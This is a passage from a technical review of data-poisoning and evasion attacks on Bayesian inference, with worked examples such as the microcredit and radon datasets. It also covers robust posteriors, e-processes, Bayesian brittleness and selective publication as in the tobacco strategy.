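An attacker can only delete or copy whole observations, so the weights must be whole numbers, which makes the best attack hard to find. Carreau and colleagues tried both rounding the fractional solution and searching in whole steps, but neither method is guaranteed to find the best attack. In one simulation, the rounding methods ended further from the target once the budget exceeded 40 changes. The results are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and a failed attack does not prove that a dataset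 is safe.

### Moving one coefficient

In that simulation, the data were 100 points scattered around a line with a slope of 0.3. The target posterior had a mean slope of zero but was otherwise the same as the original. The attack deleted or copied points with high leverage, whose position gives them a large influence on the fitted line. After 20 such changes, the resulting posterior overlapped substantially with the target, and after 30 the two had almost the same mean.

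An attacker can also change how certain the learner is. Points far from the centre of the data determine a slope most precisely, so deleting them widens the slope's posterior and copying them narrows it. The attack doubled the posterior's standard deviation with 25 changes and nearly tripled it with 40. Narrowing the posterior was harder. Attacks designed to do this reduced the standard deviation by about a quarter and also moved the mean.

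The researchers then tested the attack on a standard dataset of Boston house prices, with 404 entries and 13 characteristics for each. On the true data, the coefficient for the number of rooms had a posterior mean of 3.2. Thirty changes, about 7% of the data, reduced it to 0.8, and 50 changes concentrated the posterior near zero. The attack mainly deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. Most of the other coefficients, such as the one for a house's age, hardly moved, so an analyst who checked them against earlier studies would have found little wrong.

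### Reversing the result of a trial

The attack on a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico needed a much smaller share of the data. The trial covered 16,560 businesses, and the model estimated the average effect of the loans on profit. On the true data, the posterior mean was −4.71, with a standard deviation of 6.02, so there was no reliable evidence that the loans raised profits. Carreau and colleagues made 20 changes, equal to 0.12% of the data, and the mean rose to 6.28, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who expands programmes whose interval lies above zero would therefore expand this one.

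The attack succeeded only because it also narrowed the posterior, reducing the standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22. Had the standard deviation stayed at 6.02, the interval around the new mean would have run from about −5.5 to 18.1 and included zero. The attack also substantially changed the model's estimate of how much profits vary, so it was less selective than the attack on house prices.

In a further test, the attacker could delete only one business. One treated business had a result so extreme that deleting it would strongly raise the estimated effect. When the target posterior came from data in which every treated business earned 100 more, the attack deleted a different business, because removing the outlier would also have changed the noise estimate and so increased the overall distance from the target. The attack deleted the outlier only when the target added 10,000 to each treated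 business's profit.

### Aiming at one average or one decision

An attacker who cares only about the effect of the loans gains nothing by preserving the noise estimate. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas remove the need for a complete target posterior in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*. Their attacker picks one or more quantities $h(\theta)$, such as a single coefficient, and a target for the posterior average of each. The attack then minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the averages and their targets. Each observation's influence on an average is a covariance, which the attacker can again estimate from posterior samples:

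$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}[h(\theta)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big(h(\theta),\ \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\big)$$

With this freedom, the attacker's optimization problem is no longer convex, so the search may settle on an attack that is not the best, even though no small adjustment improves it. The convergence theorem guarantees only an approximation to such an attack, and the error bound does not shrink to zero when the number of samples per step is fixed.

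Targeting a single coefficient rather than the whole posterior can make an attack more effective but cause more side effects. In a simulation with 200 observations and two strongly correlated predictors, the attacker tried to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0 with 100 changes. Targeting that coefficient alone succeeded, but it also moved the second from about −0.8 to 0.7. Targeting the whole posterior left the second near −0.6 but brought the first down only to 0.5. Because the predictors rise and fall together, many combinations of coefficients forecast the data almost equally well, and the first attack moved the posterior from one such combination toward another.

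Naveiro and colleagues next attacked a survey of zinc in 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. On the true data, frequently flooded sites had more zinc, with a coefficient of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer wanting to build on flood-prone land might want to hide this link. Deleting 20 samples reduced the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

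Naveiro and colleagues also scored each site by how strongly it supported a flooding effect and deleted the 20 with the highest scores. The coefficient's posterior median fell only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of those sites were among the 20 that the successful attack had deleted. The model includes other soil characteristics and the similarity of neighbouring sites, so the effect of deleting one sample depends on which others remain.

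A decision can be easier to change than an estimate, since the attacker only has to push one average across a threshold. In the radon example, a regulator must decide whether to require work to reduce this radioactive gas in a new home in Lake County, Minnesota. The work costs 2,000, and the regulator requires it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. With data from 919 homes in 85 counties, the expected health cost was 2,188. Deleting seven homes from the data, none of them in Lake County, lowered it to 1,976 and reversed the decision, while deleting six fell just short.

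Deletions elsewhere affected Lake County because the model estimates each county's radon level partly from its own homes and partly from a trend across all counties that links radon to soil uranium. The deletions lowered the level predicted for Lake County, which accounted for about 173 of the fall in expected cost. They also reduced the predicted variation between homes. This accounted for another 46, because very high readings contribute heavily to the expected cost. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was fairly close, so the example does not show that seven deletions would change a typical decision.

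### When a few observations are enough

Economists have studied the same fragility without assuming an attacker. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) estimate the smallest share of a dataset whose removal would reverse a conclusion. They find that this share depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, and that the fragility can persist as the sample grows.

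Deleting one of $n$ observations moves a simple average by about that observation's distance from the average, divided by $n$. Suppose 10,000 normally distributed observations have an average of 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.01, so the average is two standard errors above zero. Deleting the 72 largest observations, about 0.7% of the data, brings it down to zero. With a million observations, the same average would be 20 standard errors above zero, but deleting the largest 0.7% would still bring it down to zero. Standard errors measure the effect of random sampling, which averages out in a large sample, while an attacker's deletions all move the average in the same direction.

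If the microcredit trial's two groups were of equal size, the posterior's standard deviation implies that profits typically varied by about 390 around the group average, roughly 80 times the estimated effect. But 20 changes among 16,560 normally distributed observations would move such an estimate by only about half a standard error. The attack moved it by 1.8 of the original standard deviations, which suggests that a few extreme profits gave the attacker much more leverage. The attack had no such advantage on the soil data, where it moved the flooding coefficient by about three of its original standard deviations. Deleting the 20 largest of 152 normally distributed observations would move their average by about the same number of standard errors.

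Carreau and colleagues tested how noise affects the attack by making 10 changes to simulated datasets of 100 points. When the points lay almost exactly on a line, the attack had almost no effect. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the attack reduced the average posterior mean of the slope to about 0.05, although the true slope was 0.3. An attacker who can only delete or copy observations needs some that already support a different conclusion from the rest.

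Analysts can use the same calculations to audit their own conclusions. Broderick and colleagues' method ranks observations once, by their influence on the original result. Naveiro and colleagues note that the simplest version of their attack does essentially the same when it targets a single average and only deletes observations. But the ranking becomes outdated as observations are deleted. On the soil data, the attack that ranked observations once missed its target even with 40 deletions. One that recalculated the ranking after every deletion reached it with 30, and the two that optimised fractional weights before rounding them were close with 20. An auditor who ranks the data only once may therefore overestimate how many deletions a conclusion can withstand.

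### Attackers who alter values

*Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026) studies an attacker who changes the recorded values. According to Naveiro and colleagues, the analysis also starts from a complete target posterior and covers models in which the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form. In these models, the data affect the posterior only through a few totals, such as the number of observations and their sum.

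The simplest model of this kind estimates the mean of normal data with known noise. With a very weak prior, the posterior mean is the average of the $n$ observations, so changing one value by $\Delta$ moves it by $\Delta/n$. A single unrestricted change can therefore move the posterior mean anywhere, but an attacker who can only delete and copy observations cannot push it outside the range of the true data.

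A check for implausible values would catch such a large change, but small ones can add up. If an attacker raises each of 10,000 values by 3% of the noise's standard deviation, the average rises by three standard errors even though every record still looks ordinary. Because this attack alters every record, an auditor could expose it by comparing a modest number of them with their originals, provided the measurements are exact enough to reveal such small differences.

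### What the attacker must know

The deletion and copying attacks generally assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. To reverse the radon decision, the attacker must also know the costs the regulator assigns to each outcome.

The prior may be the least important of these. Carreau and colleagues planned attacks on the house-price model under one prior and tested them on models with another. In a model with a vague prior, an attack planned for that prior reduced the rooms coefficient to 0.61, while one planned for a horseshoe prior, which pulls weak coefficients towards zero, reduced it to 0.75. With hundreds of observations, the likelihood largely determines which ones matter, and the attacks planned under the two priors targeted similar houses.

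A strong prior limited the damage. With a prior centred on 3 and a variance of 0.01, an attacker who knew the prior could reduce the coefficient only from 3.10 to 1.38. With a variance of 0.1, the prior gave little protection, and the coefficient fell to 0.67. The strong prior helped because its centre was close to the estimate from the true data. If its centre had been wrong, it would have limited the influence of genuine data in the same way.

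These transfer tests changed only the prior, so the attacker still had the full dataset and the correct likelihood. They support the claim that an insider doesn't need to know every detail of the analysis, but not the claim that an outsider could plan the same attack without seeing the data.

### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Removing repeated records would undo the copying, but it would also discard valid evidence from the many real datasets that contain genuine duplicates. In the extreme case of the coin, it would reduce any series of flips containing both results to one head and one tail.

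It does not affect deletions either, which Carreau and colleagues consider much harder to detect. The attacks on the soil and radon data used only deletions. Every remaining record is true, as it is when journals publish only selected results, and the analyst can notice the gap only by comparing the dataset with an independent account of what it should contain. Posteriors that give less weight to outliers may limit what an attacker gains by copying one, but they cannot restore a deleted observation.

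### Changing the input to a finished model

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data may still be able to alter the inputs to a trained model, which computer scientists call evasion. Evasion leaves the posterior over the parameters unchanged, so it harms only the forecasts for the altered inputs, whereas poisoned training data can affect every later forecast.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, study attackers who alter an input by at most a fixed distance. In one test, the attacker tried to move a linear model's forecasts of California house values to twice the average value in the training data. The typical gap between forecast and target was 2.27 before the attack. Changes of size 0.2 reduced it to 0.36, and changes of size 0.5 to 0.025. A similar model of buildings' heating needs was harder to manipulate, as changes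 of size 0.5 reduced its gap only from 5.96 to 3.52.

The attacker can also target the model's uncertainty. In a linear model, a forecast's variance is the noise in the outcome plus the uncertainty about the coefficients. Changing the input can't affect the noise, but the uncertainty about the coefficients grows as the input moves away from the training data. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set gets larger, which leaves the attacker little to exploit, so Arce and colleagues demonstrated this attack on a model trained on only ten observations.

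They found a more serious weakness in a Bayesian neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network was normally more uncertain about images of letters than about digits, so an operator could use its uncertainty to reject images that weren't digits. Small changes to the images nearly eliminated this difference. It was easier to make the network uncertain about digits than confident about letters, but either effect makes this check less reliable.

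Evasion attacks also worked with incomplete knowledge. In a test on wine, the attacker altered the reported chemical measurements to raise a neural network's estimate of the wine's market value to 3. An attacker who did not know the network's structure did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data missed the target by about 0.73. Knowing the measurements mattered more. An attacker who knew the seven most informative of the 11 measurements missed by 0.43, while one who knew only the seven least informative missed by 1.36.

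## Posteriors designed to discount contaminated data

Statisticians were designing methods for unreliable data long before anyone studied data poisoning. They were mostly concerned with recording errors and outliers, but several of their guarantees hold whatever values the bad data take, including values chosen by an attacker.

### A share of the data from an unknown source

In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber described contaminated data as a mixture:

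$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon H$$

Here $P$ is the distribution the learner wants to know about, $H$ is an arbitrary distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data that comes from $H$. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) also uses a broader version, in which $Q$ can be any distribution within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ from $P$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a fair coin and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the broader version allows the chance of heads to rise to 0.55, while the mixture can raise it to at most 0.525, because half of the replaced flips would have been heads anyway. The broader version also covers attacks that alter every record slightly. Raising every value in a normally distributed dataset by 3% of the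 standard deviation, as in the previous section, moves the distribution by only 0.012.

A single bad value can overturn the result of ordinary Bayesian updating when one observation can change the log-likelihood without limit. Suppose 100 measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a rival hypothesis says the mean is 1. Each measurement $x$ adds $x - 0.5$ to the rival's log-odds, so the genuine measurements leave the rival about 50 nats behind. Replacing one of them with the value 51 puts it ahead. A sufficiently extreme value can do this in a dataset of any size, so the breakdown point is zero. A coin flip in the running example, by contrast, can change the log-odds by at most 0.916.

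### Limiting the influence of each observation

The oldest repair is a likelihood with heavier tails, which treats extreme values as unsurprising. The Cauchy distribution is an example:

$$f(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\,\big(1 + (x-\theta)^2\big)}$$

Under this likelihood, the measurement of 51 adds only 0.04 to the log-odds of the rival. The most damaging value is about 1.6, which adds 0.96 and looks ordinary. An attacker who wants to move this learner must therefore plant many plausible values instead of one absurd one. Minsker, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Robust and scalable Bayes via a median of subset posterior measures*, point out that Bayesian methods usually assume a model of the outliers, and an attacker has no reason to follow that model. Even when the data are clean and normally distributed, a learner who fits this Cauchy distribution needs about 31% more measurements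 to locate the centre as precisely as one who fits a normal distribution.

The density power divergence keeps the learner's original model and changes how it scores the data. *Robust Empirical Bayes Small Area Estimation with Density Power Divergence* (2017) credits the score to Basu and colleagues, who published it in 1998, and uses it in place of the log-likelihood:

$$q_\beta(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,f(x \mid \theta)^\beta - \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f(t \mid \theta)^{1+\beta}\,dt$$

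The posterior is then proportional to the prior times $\exp\big(\sum_i q_\beta(x_i \mid \theta)\big)$. Ghosh and Basu developed this Bayesian version in *Robust Bayes Estimation using the Density Power Divergence*, which *On Robust Pseudo-Bayes Estimation for the Independent Non-homogeneous Set-up* (2019) cites. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the log-likelihood plus a constant, giving ordinary Bayesian updating.

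With a positive $\beta$, an observation that is nearly impossible under a hypothesis adds almost nothing to the first term, whereas it would greatly reduce the log-likelihood. The second term does not depend on the data. In the normal example it is the same for both means, so with $\beta = 0.5$ no measurement can change the log-odds by more than 1.26, and the value 51 has practically no effect. On clean data, this setting needs about 19% more measurements for the same precision. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces the extra measurements to about 1% but raises the limit on each measurement's influence to 9.1.

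Neither repair helps with the coin. Coin flips have no extreme values for a heavy-tailed likelihood to discount, and the density power score makes the attack slightly easier. With $\beta = 1$, each head adds 0.21 to the score of the 0.8 rival relative to the fair coin, and each tail subtracts 0.39. The two hypotheses tie at 650 heads in 1,000 flips, so the attacker must alter 151 flips, compared with 161 under ordinary updating.

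### Treating the data as approximate

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the idea that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that would have followed the model. The learner should then condition on the ideal data being close to the record, since it has no grounds for assuming that the two are identical. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies in the two datasets. Because the learner rarely knows how much corruption to expect, they give the permitted divergence an exponential distribution with mean $1/c$. The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately

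$$\pi_c(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\,c/(c+n)}$$

The power $c/(c+n)$ shrinks as data accumulate, and the $n$ observations count as only $nc/(n+c)$, which never exceeds $c$. For a coin that is fair before corruption, Miller and Dunson suggest $c = 1/(2\varepsilon^2)$ if the corruption might shift the share of heads by about $\varepsilon$. A shift of 0.02 gives $c = 1{,}250$.

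With equal priors, the power multiplies the log-odds between two fixed hypotheses by a positive number, so it cannot change which one is ahead. After 1,000 flips with $c = 1{,}250$, the power is 0.56. This shrinks the fair coin's lead on the unaltered record from 223 nats to 124, but the 0.8 rival still overtakes it at the 161st altered flip. With 165 altered flips, the learner still favors the wrong hypothesis but is less certain, giving the rival a probability of 96%, compared with more than 99% under ordinary updating.

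The coarsened posterior does better in Miller and Dunson's own coin example because the fair coin competes there with a flexible hypothesis, that the probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. That hypothesis can fit any record, but it starts at a disadvantage because its prior is spread so widely. Suppose tampering raises the share of heads to 51%. After 100,000 flips, ordinary updating puts the odds against the fair coin at roughly two million to one. The coarsened posterior still gives the fair coin about 96%, because its capped sample size never provides enough evidence to overcome the alternative's initial disadvantage. At 56% heads, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects the fair coin.

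The tolerance has to match the attack, but a large tolerance also limits how confident the learner can become on honest data. If an attacker keeps turning one flip in five from tails to heads, the record has 70% heads, and with $c = 1{,}250$ the rival's lead approaches 68 nats. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$ lowers $c$ to 12.5 and limits that lead to odds of about 2 to 1. However many honest flips it sees, the same learner can never put the odds on the fair coin above about 16 to 1. Miller and Dunson consider this lack of concentration appropriate when the data are corrupted, but call it the method's main disadvantage when there is less corruption than expected.

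### The median of ten posteriors

Minsker and colleagues divide the data into $m$ separate blocks, compute a posterior $\Pi^{(j)}$ from each, and take their geometric median, the distribution with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\hat\Pi = \arg\min_{\Pi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left\|\Pi - \Pi^{(j)}\right\|$$

Suppose 1,000 normal measurements with a true mean of 0 are split into ten blocks of 100, and an attacker replaces three values, each in a different block, with 10,000. The ordinary posterior for the mean then centres on 30. Three of the block posteriors centre on about 100, and the other seven remain near 0. If the seven were identical and the three all lay at a distance $D$ from them, a candidate between the two groups, at distance $x$ from the seven, would have a total distance to the ten block posteriors of $7x + 3(D - x) = 3D + 4x$. This is smallest at $x = 0$, so the median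 stays with the honest blocks however large $D$ is.

An attacker would gain a majority of the blocks by replacing one value in each of six blocks, which is only 0.6% of the data. Tolerating a minority of bad blocks can therefore mean tolerating only a very small share of bad observations. Minsker and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown point is zero in general, because the ratio of blocks to observations normally approaches zero as the dataset grows.

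The theorem also needs many blocks to give a useful guarantee. If each honest posterior is within distance $r$ of the truth with probability at least 6/7, the theorem bounds the probability that the median is more than $1.52r$ from the truth, and this bound falls exponentially with the number of blocks, $m$. For ten honest blocks, the bound is 9%. If three of the ten are bad, it rises to 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. With 300 bad blocks among 1,000, the same proportion, it is about 1%.

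On clean data, the median of ten posteriors is about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as wide as the full posterior, because each block contains only a tenth of the data. Minsker and colleagues correct this by raising each block's likelihood to the power $m$, as if every observation had occurred $m$ times. The correction worked well in their experiments, but their proof for it requires rather strong assumptions.

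In the coin example, splitting the data helps an attacker who knows the blocks. If each block of 100 flips has 50 heads, 17 alterations are enough to reverse a block, so reversing six takes 102. Reversing the ordinary posterior takes 161. The attacker needs fewer alterations against the split data because they can be concentrated in six blocks, just as a party can win most districts with a minority of votes. Assigning flips to blocks at random after the attack would remove this advantage by spreading the alterations evenly.

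### Testing a hypothesis as the data arrive

A learner watching a stream of data may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and an attacker can exploit that with a brief run of misleading results. Saha and Ramdas address this with an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. It resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, their expected wealth never rises above 1.

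For two fixed hypotheses $P_0$ and $P_1$, the usual choice of wealth is the product of the likelihood ratios $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, which one extreme observation can ruin. Following Huber, Saha and Ramdas clip each ratio to lie between a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$, both of which depend on $\varepsilon$. They then divide by the largest average that the clipped ratio $r(x)$ could have under contamination:

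$$R_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r(x_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r(X)] + (b-a)\,\varepsilon}$$

The division keeps expected wealth from growing as long as each observation comes from a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P_0$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $R_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, at every sample size and under any stopping rule. $\varepsilon$ need only be less than half the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$, since otherwise contamination could make the two indistinguishable.

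For the fair coin and the 0.8 rival, the distance is 0.3, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.15. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each head multiplies the wealth by 1.41 and each tail by 0.49, compared with 1.6 and 0.4 in the ordinary test. An attacker who raises the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.55 has at most a 5% chance of ever pushing the robust wealth to 20. The same attacker would push the ordinary likelihood ratio to 20 between 9% and 13% of the time. But the robust test is slower if the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, needing roughly 22 flips to reach 20, compared with 16 for the ordinary test.

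The adversary in this theorem may choose a new distribution for each observation after studying all the earlier data, but it must stay within $\varepsilon$ at each step and cannot save unused contamination for later. Nine heads in a row take the robust wealth past 20. The theorem does not cover an attacker free to alter any 50 flips in 1,000, who could produce that run at the start with fewer than five alterations on average. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, describe a related model in which an adversary replaces a share of a finished dataset after seeing all of it. They show that intervals able to withstand replacement of a share $2\varepsilon$ also withstand contamination of $\varepsilon$, with a slightly higher chance of error, but they do not claim the reverse.

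Wang and Ramdas estimate a mean when the learner knows the contamination level $\varepsilon$ and an upper limit $\sigma$ on the standard deviation. At the chosen confidence level, their intervals contain the uncontaminated mean at all times simultaneously. No method with this guarantee can reliably produce intervals narrower than $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ for every distribution, so 1% contamination can leave an interval $0.1\sigma$ wide however much data arrives. When $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/7, their own intervals are provably at most 28 times that minimum width with high probability, and in simulations they were much narrower than this bound. The intervals remain finite for any $\varepsilon$ below 8/13, but they may be very wide.

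A test built around one alternative can miss others. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the robust wealth against the fair coin shrinks, because 0.6 is closer to the fair coin's 0.5 than to the alternative's 0.8. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a test that needs no named alternative when the data take finitely many values. The test estimates the alternative from past observations, and eventually rejects if the source lies outside the tolerated range and gives every value positive probability. For a coin, having to learn the alternative lowers log wealth by at most $\log(n+1)$ nats on average, or 6.9 after 1,000 flips, compared with a bettor who knew it from the start.

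The simulations in both of these papers, from 2023 and 2024, drew the bad values at random from heavy-tailed distributions and did not test an attacker who optimises each value against the method. The theorems cover such an attacker within their limits, but the simulations provide little evidence of how much damage one could do beyond those limits.

### Deleted observations

Deletion leaves no outlier for these methods to discount. The table compares the posteriors on the coin record of 500 heads and 500 tails, with equal priors and an attacker who promotes the 0.8 rival. The median row assumes the attacker knows the blocks.

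| Method | Tails to turn into heads | Tails to delete | Fair coin's lead on the honest record (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 161 | 244 | 223 |
| Density power, $\beta = 1$ | 151 | 231 | 90 |
| Coarsened, $c = 1{,}250$ | 161 | 244 | 124 |
| Median of ten blocks | 102 | 150 | 22 |

On this record, all three robust posteriors assign a lower probability to the truth, and none makes either attack harder. They should do better when a few extreme observations largely determine the result, as appeared to be the case in the microcredit trial. Limiting the influence of each profit figure also limits what an attacker gains by deleting it, but it would not stop an attacker who deletes many ordinary observations.

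The e-process can tolerate deletion without detecting it. If an attacker discards each tail with probability 18% as it arrives, the share of heads among the surviving flips is just under 55%, so the guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ still holds. Heavier deletion would eventually make the 2026 test reject the fair coin, but the test cannot distinguish a biased coin from a censored record. It could serve as an alarm for deletion only if the learner knew from another source that the coin was fair.

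### Small changes to the model

An attacker, or a careless analyst, might also change the hypotheses instead of the data. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) find that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. When observations are continuous, however, a slight change to any given model can produce any desired conclusion, so two people who use almost identical models and see the same data can reach opposite conclusions.

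As a simplified case, suppose an instrument records a value to many decimal places, and two hypotheses each give that exact reading a probability of one in a million. If we edit the first hypothesis by moving nearly all of that probability to other readings, leaving one in a trillion, the total variation distance between its old and new versions is less than one in a million. Yet the edit changes the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of a million. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives a similar example, in which one model leads to an estimate of 1/2 and a nearly identical model leads to an estimate close to 1.

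How alarming this is depends on what "nearly identical" means. Owhadi and colleagues note that many statisticians consider total variation too strict a measure of closeness and prefer weaker ones, such as the Prokhorov metric, which also counts two distributions as close if their values differ slightly. They prove brittleness under both. Using Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't remove the problem either, because the edit above has a divergence of only 0.000013 nats. A stricter rule would require the two versions' densities to agree within 1% at every point. One observation could then change the odds by no more than about 2%, but 1,000 observations could still shift the log odds by about 20 nats.

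The edit works only if it falls exactly where the data fall, so the danger comes mainly from someone who can adjust the model after seeing the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the effect does not seem to be limited to Bayesian methods.

Rounding the data more coarsely would help. If every possible reading has a probability of at least 1%, moving a total probability of one in a million changes any likelihood by at most one part in 10,000. But rounding also discards detail that could have separated the hypotheses, which fits the suggestion by Owhadi and colleagues that learning and robustness conflict.

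## True results selected to mislead a community

Someone can promote a false hypothesis without altering any observations by choosing when to stop collecting them. An experimenter might report everything up to the point where the false hypothesis looks best. Ville's inequality, which the robust test in the previous section relied on, limits how often this can succeed. Jean Ville proved it in his 1939 thesis. According to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009), the thesis also introduced martingales, the betting processes behind the proof, into probability theory.

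### Stopping at a favourable moment

Let $p$ be the true hypothesis and $q$ a false one, and let $R_n$ be the likelihood ratio of $q$ to $p$ after $n$ observations, starting from $R_0 = 1$. The next observation $y$ multiplies the ratio by $q(y)/p(y)$. Averaging over the outcomes that are possible under $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{n+1} \mid \text{past}] = R_n \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = R_n \sum_y q(y) \;\le\; R_n$$

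The false hypothesis's lead therefore has no tendency to grow. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same proof for posterior odds.

Now suppose the experimenter stops as soon as the ratio reaches $k$, or after $N$ observations if it never does. Stopping freezes the ratio at its current value, which cannot raise its average, so the average of the final ratio $R_\tau$ is still at most 1. The ratio is never negative, and whenever it reaches $k$ it adds at least $k$ to the average in proportion to the chance of that happening:

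$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R_\tau] \;\ge\; k \cdot P(R_n \ge k \text{ for some } n \le N)$$

Dividing by $k$ and letting $N$ grow without limit gives Ville's inequality:

$$P(R_n \ge k \text{ for some } n) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}$$

When the coin is fair, the chance that the 0.8 rival ever leads the fair-coin hypothesis by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, even if the experimenter watches every flip and can keep flipping forever. The exact chance is between 1/32 and 1/20, because each head multiplies the ratio by 1.6, so the ratio is still below 32 when it first passes 20. By contrast, someone who recalculates an ordinary significance test after every flip will eventually get a result below the 5% threshold from a fair coin, and can stop there.

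The inequality applies to one false hypothesis named in advance. If there are 100 false rivals, the experimenter can promote whichever has been luckiest, and the chance that at least one leads the truth by 20 to 1 may be far above 5%. A Bayesian learner has some protection because the combined odds of all the rivals against the truth are a weighted sum of such ratios. By the same inequality, the chance that those combined odds ever grow twentyfold is still at most 5%.

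The proof also requires the true hypothesis to give the right probabilities for each observation, whatever came before. The experimenter's choices may depend only on past results, since someone who saw the next result before deciding whether to record it could skip every unfavourable one. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that the inequality covers decisions to stop or continue, but does not by itself permit changes to later experiments. The one-step calculation still works after such a change if both hypotheses give probabilities for the new experiment.

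Finally, the experimenter must report every observation from the first to the last. An experimenter who can abandon an unfavourable record and start again will eventually get a favourable one. If each attempt has a 4% chance of reaching 20 to 1, getting there will take about 25 attempts on average, and readers who see only the successful record cannot distinguish it from an honest one.

### A thousand patients and no false result

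Suppose that an established treatment succeeds for 50% of patients and a new one for 55%. Researchers try the new treatment on 1,000 patients, and an opponent publishes only those studies in which it succeeded for fewer than half. In a study of ten patients, the chance of such a result is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.55^i\, 0.45^{10-i} = 0.262$$

For a study of 100 patients, the same calculation gives a 0.135 probability of a misleading result. The researchers would therefore get about 26 misleading studies if they ran 100 studies of ten patients each, but only about 1.3 if they ran ten studies of 100 patients each.

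The 26 small studies contain about 260 patients, of whom only 35% recovered. Suppose a reader starts with equal odds on two hypotheses, that the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time or 45% of the time. Each failure adds 0.201 nats to the log-odds of the 45% hypothesis, and each success subtracts the same amount. After the 26 studies, the reader favours the 45% hypothesis by about 8 million to 1. With the results from all 1,000 patients, the reader would have favoured the 55% hypothesis by roughly 500 million to 1.

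The large studies are much less useful to the opponent. Their misleading results shift the log-odds by an average of 1.6 nats, or odds of about 5 to 1, and there is a 24% chance that all ten studies come out at half or better, which leaves the opponent nothing to publish. As in the attacks on a single dataset, the opponent deletes true data, but here it can only delete whole studies, so their size determines how much damage it can do.

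### Policymakers, scientists and a propagandist

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use research of their own to answer the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who documented this campaign, called it the tobacco strategy. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models whether such a campaign could mislead people who follow Bayes' rule.

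The scientists in the model choose between action A, which they know succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$. They know only that B is either better than A by $\epsilon$ or worse by $\epsilon$, and they start with random beliefs about which. In each round:

1. Every scientist who thinks B is better tries it $n$ times. The others use A and learn nothing new.
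2. Each scientist updates on these results and on those of the colleagues to whom they are connected, either two neighbours in a ring or everyone.
3. Policymakers, who begin sceptical of B, update on the results of the $k$ scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist, who sees the results of all $K$ scientists, passes every result that favours A to every policymaker. The policymakers update on these too.

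The simulations had between 4 and 50 scientists, between 1 and 1,000 trials per study, and success rates for B between 51% and 70%. Weatherall and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs for each combination of these values, leaving out runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer. In many of the combinations, the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better while every scientist became more than 99% certain that B was.

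The figures from the 1,000 patients explain much of this. When a scientist tests B on ten patients and its true success rate is 55%, the full result moves a policymaker 0.201 nats toward the truth on average. The same study gives the propagandist a misleading result 26% of the time. Each misleading result moves the policymaker 0.607 nats away from the truth on average, which is 0.159 nats when averaged over all studies. The policymaker hears full results from $k$ scientists and misleading ones from all $K$, so beliefs drift toward the truth only if $0.201k$ exceeds $0.159K$, which requires hearing from at least 79% of the scientists directly. With 100 patients per study, hearing from 8% is enough.

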